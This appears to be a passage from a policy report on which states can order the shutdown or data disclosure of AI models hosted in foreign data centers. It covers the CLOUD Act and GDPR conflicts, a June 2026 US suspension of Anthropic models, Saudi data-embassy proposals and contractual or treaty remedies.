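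Which state can control a shutdown also depends on the kind of operator. Staff at an infrastructure cloud can usually suspend a customer remotely, even from another continent, so the operator's home state could have a model stopped before the host state learned of it. A colocation provider has to send someone to the customer's cabinet, and the host state can forbid that person to touch the equipment.

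### How much foreign capacity American companies run

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* compiled a list of 775 data center projects outside the United States to estimate how often a foreign government can claim authority over a data center through its operator. In mid-2024, the researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, first with the AI search tool Perplexity and then with ordinary searches, and checked every entry by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Few sources gave the number of chips, so the study used investment value as a rough substitute for computing capacity.

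| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company in another country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

By these figures, the average American-run project is worth about four times as much as the average project run by anyone else. American companies accounted for all the investment with a known operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did in eight. Only five countries had a mix of the two. A government that asks for local data centers in the name of sovereignty may therefore get ones that a foreign company runs.

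The 48 percent figure is uncertain mainly because over a third of the value has no identified operator. American companies run 75 percent of the value with a known operator. If they also ran all of the unattributed projects, their share would be 84 percent. The 48 percent figure could also be too high, since China underreports its projects and some planned sites will never open. The data also predate the Gulf campuses announced in 2025.

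The study combines its result with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States. American authorities would then have a claim over about 76 percent of global capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48), or 80 percent using the share for AI projects. The 54 percent estimate comes from a report on hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that the biggest internet companies use, so it may not hold for computing in general.

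A share of investment is also a poor guide to what an American order could achieve at a given site. The study counts a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services there, and its list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out data center space for customers' own servers. The US government could order Equinix to disconnect a tenant in Singapore, but Equinix doesn't have the tenant's prompts and so couldn't hand them over.

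### An American cloud in Frankfurt serving a Chinese model

Suppose an American cloud company sells access to Kimi K3 from a data center in Frankfurt. Germany is the host state, the United States is the operator's state and China is the developer's state. A German hospital group uses the service to summarise patients' notes. Another customer, who lives in Germany, uses it to break into a water utility in Ohio and another in Bavaria. The company has kept that customer's prompts because its filter flagged them.

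The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a cloud provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if it stores them abroad, so the FBI can use a warrant to get prompts stored in another country. Congress passed the Act after Microsoft had spent more than four years resisting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Investigators still need a judge to find probable cause of a crime before they can get the content of communications.

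The prompts are also personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to disclose them is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still disclose the prompts voluntarily if it has another lawful ground for sending them abroad. These grounds are narrow, though the one for important public interests might cover an attack on a water supply. If the company discloses the prompts without a valid ground, it faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

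The company could ask the American court to cancel the warrant. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for this, but only where disclosure might break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. As of 2025, Britain and Australia had such agreements in force, and the EU was still negotiating. Where there is no agreement, the company has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which the judge weighs the importance of the evidence, other ways of getting it and the interests of both countries. The company might well lose, because the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law against disclosure did not stop American courts from ordering it.

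Countries other than the United States also order cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data stored in France, Britain and Australia. French officials had warned OVHcloud that handing the data over directly would break French law. The company appealed.

The Frankfurt case is easier to resolve because the German police want the same prompts. The FBI can send a request under the legal assistance treaty between the United States and the EU, and German authorities can get the data and pass them on. This can be slow. In 2013 a White House review group found that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In the meantime, the company can preserve the prompts without breaking either country's law.

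German prosecutors can use ordinary German procedure if the cloud provider's responsible office is in Germany. If the office is in Luxembourg or Ireland, they can use the EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026. It gives the provider ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the data is stored. American law doesn't stop the provider from handing over connection logs, but it generally forbids American providers from giving the content of customers' communications to foreign governments that have no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether this ban covers data kept abroad.

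### When one state wants the model off and another wants it on

Suppose Washington orders the company to stop serving K3 everywhere. That order would have a weaker legal basis than the warrant. K3's weights are public, so export law hardly applies to them, and the November 2026 rule on remote access concerns computing power for Chinese companies, not German hospitals. The president could instead impose sanctions on Moonshot and forbid American companies to deal with it. But the sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok block a ban in court in 2020, and the cloud company could argue that published weights qualify.

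American sanctions have already affected cloud services in Europe. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

The hospital group could ask a German court to order the company to honour its contract, and each breach of that order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Wilfully violating American sanctions can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so a company that compared the penalties would comply with the sanctions.

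Germany's physical control of the site gives it little power to keep K3 running. Police could seize the servers, but they couldn't run K3 on them without the company's software and staff. Forcing an operator to stop is generally easier than forcing it to continue, so an operator facing conflicting orders will usually end up stopping. That is reassuring if K3 is attacking a water supply, but much less so if the order to stop arises from a trade dispute.

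The hospital's best protection is that anyone can host K3. The hospital could move to a European cloud, though probably not immediately. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch after at most two months' notice, with a transition that normally lasts up to 30 days, but sanctions can take effect at once.

If a South Korean developer were running a closed model on the company's chips (case A), American investigators might want the weights as well. Weights are mostly not personal data, so Article 48 of the GDPR would rarely apply. Article 32 of the Data Act, which covers non-personal data, requires cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. Encryption may protect the weights better if the developer alone holds the keys.

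The conflict would look different in Asia. Singapore's data protection law has no direct equivalent of Article 48, so the American warrant would cause less trouble there. China forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. In July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about ten days.

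### The American order of June 2026

The developer's state can interrupt a service without giving the operator an order. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

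The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad because US export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export even when they are in the country. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that compliance extends to software that calls a model automatically, so a company may be using a restricted model without any employee logging in.

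The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored its own services the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it would re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", which means customers of those clouds had also lost the model. A bank in Singapore could have lost access even if the model ran on machines a few kilometres away, the operator had done nothing wrong and no Singaporean official had objected.

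Host states had no formal part in ending the suspension either. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the American government expanded early access to some future models and their safeguards. Users everywhere benefit from the improved filter, which blocks the technique that prompted the order in over 99 percent of cases. But Singapore gained no early access and no right to advance warning of any future suspension.

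The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available. A hospital that had already tested one of them as a backup could have switched quickly. A host state could reasonably require such a backup for critical services that depend on a closed foreign model.

It could also favour open-weight models, which no foreign government can withdraw. Anthropic's tests found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had prompted the order, but Washington couldn't have recalled it from the world's data centers. That makes K2.7 a safer choice for a hospital worried about losing its service, but also a greater concern for regulators, who may one day need to stop every copy.

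### Data embassies

Some states offer to give up part of their claim to authority to attract foreign data. One way they do this is by hosting a data embassy, which is a facility, or a separate part of one, that operates under a foreign state's law. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important government databases there, with protection similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg can't enter the site or seize the data without Estonia's consent.

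Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would let foreign companies as well as governments host data in the kingdom under foreign law, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. Public consultation ended in May 2025. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the draft has not become law and, despite its name, doesn't regulate AI models. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, published after a May 2026 paper on the subject, still describes it as a draft.

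Saudi Arabia's draft AI law has three types of hub. The table draws on Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | A foreign government | A foreign operator, with its government's backing | Customers of an approved service provider |
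| Legal basis | Agreement between the two states | Agreement between the two states, plus one with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider |
| What foreign law covers | The hub, as far as the agreement provides | The operator's hosting and services | Customers' content only |
| Who runs the site | The foreign government | The operator, while its government ensures that it complies | The provider |
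| What Saudi Arabia can still do | Intervene in emergencies | The same, unless the agreement says otherwise | Act against hosting that could harm the kingdom or another state |

In a private hub, the foreign government would be responsible for safety. In an extended hub, that responsibility would fall to the operator, which the draft makes fully responsible for managing the site, according to Al Tamimi & Company. But the operator's duties would depend on the law that applies there. If France set up a hub under French law, the EU's AI Act would apply too, but it imposes almost no duties on hosts and covers only models on the EU market. A French operator serving a dangerous model from Riyadh to customers in Asia might have no safety duty for that model under French or Saudi law, unless the agreement added one.

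Virtual hubs would divide authority over a single machine between states. Customer content includes software, so if an American developer rented chips to run its own closed model, American law would govern the weights, and American courts could order the provider to preserve or produce them. Saudi law would presumably still cover the building, its power supply and its staff.

If the provider itself ran K3 and sold the answers, the weights would not be a customer's content. A Kenyan bank's prompts could be under Kenyan law and an Indian hospital's under Indian law, while the model that answered both remained under Saudi law. Someone investigating what K3 had done might need orders from all three countries.

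The draft lets Saudi authorities intervene in an emergency, but the summaries don't make clear whether an AI agent attacking a foreign hospital would count. The 1963 treaty on consulates is a useful precedent because it lets local authorities assume the consul's consent to enter if there is a fire or another disaster that requires prompt action. A hub agreement could also let authorities assume consent during a serious attack launched from the machines, but only to isolate them, without copying anything.

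The Saudi Council of Ministers could also end the arrangement suddenly, either to protect national security or because diplomatic relations had broken down. Virtual hubs would then keep their legal protection for at least 120 days so that customers could move. For the other two types of hub, the agreement between the two states would set the period.

A data embassy also leaves the operator subject to its home state's laws. If Amazon ran an extended hub for Germany in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia would defer to Germany, but the US CLOUD Act would still apply to Amazon. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a common framework for such facilities. A framework would have to involve the operator's home state, as well as the host and guest states, to settle who can give orders inside a facility.

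### Contracts and legal defences

Contracts are the quickest remedy because they don't need a new law. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes contracts with tables that list, for each kind of legal requirement, which party is responsible and which must help. They may also specify who talks to regulators and who pays when the rules change. A contract for hosting a foreign model could also require the operator to tell the customer about a foreign order unless the law forbids it, challenge the order if there are reasonable grounds, and help the customer move elsewhere.

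A contract can't cancel the order, however. Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud operations, but it could lose, and it might have to comply during the case. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

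Host states sometimes forbid companies to comply with foreign orders. The EU's blocking statute, for example, bans compliance with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A similar ban for AI services would give the operator an argument in an American court, but would also expose it to penalties whatever it did. The EU statute allows the European Commission to exempt a company that would otherwise suffer serious damage.

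A defence that suspends the duty while a court decides is fairer. The e-evidence regulation provides one for data requests. A provider that believes an order conflicts with a non-EU country's law has ten days to object. If the authority upholds the order, a court reviews the conflict and weighs both countries' interests, the provider's links to each and the penalties the provider might face. Until the court decides, the provider keeps the data but does not have to hand it over.

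Shutdown orders can't wait for that kind of review. A host state could excuse an operator that obeyed a foreign order to stop a model during an attack, if the operator told the host state immediately and stopped no more than the order required. This protection needn't cover sanctions or trade measures, where a few weeks' delay would endanger nobody. The operator's state could give the same protection to a company that obeyed the host state's emergency order. Both states would need to check that the operator hadn't invited the foreign order to justify dropping an unprofitable customer.

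### Agreements between states

Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's checks as equivalent to its own. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe do this for much of their certification work, but each can still do its own review. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves and let it return about ten weeks later than the Americans did. Host states could likewise recognise each other's model evaluations, customer checks and security certificates, and keep the right to check again if something went wrong. This would spare an operator from proving the same thing to each state, but it wouldn't help when one government wanted a model kept running and another wanted it shut down.

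Bilateral agreements can remove legal obstacles to cross-border orders. Under the CLOUD Act agreement between the United States and Britain, each country removes the obstacles on its side so that authorities in the other can send certain requests straight to its providers. According to the US Department of Justice, British authorities made more than 20,000 requests to American providers in the first two years, while American authorities made 63 to British providers.

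An agreement on hosted models could add rules for cutting off service. The operator's state might promise the host 72 hours' notice before a non-urgent suspension, so hospitals could switch to a backup. In an emergency, either state could have the machines isolated immediately, and the two would then discuss when to reconnect them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* also expects American claims over operators abroad to require negotiation with host states. Malaysia would have less bargaining power in such talks than the EU, and such an agreement between the United States and China is hard to imagine.

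Common minimum standards could include more countries. If every host state required a year of connection logs, the same incident form and a contact available at night, an operator could build one system for all of them. Most conflicts over how to carry out a duty would disappear. But a shared rule on logs would not have prevented the June 2026 order, which was about who could use a model.

A host state can also remove one of the claims by choosing a local operator. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published in June 2026, would make public bodies assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud services they use, according to A&O Shearman. In China, which goes further, local companies operate Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Few countries have enough domestic operators to do the same, since domestic companies run only 11 percent of the investment in the 775 projects. A local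 operator would still need chips, and every AI project for which the study had chip information used American designs. If the operator hosted a closed American model, Washington could still have the developer withdraw it.
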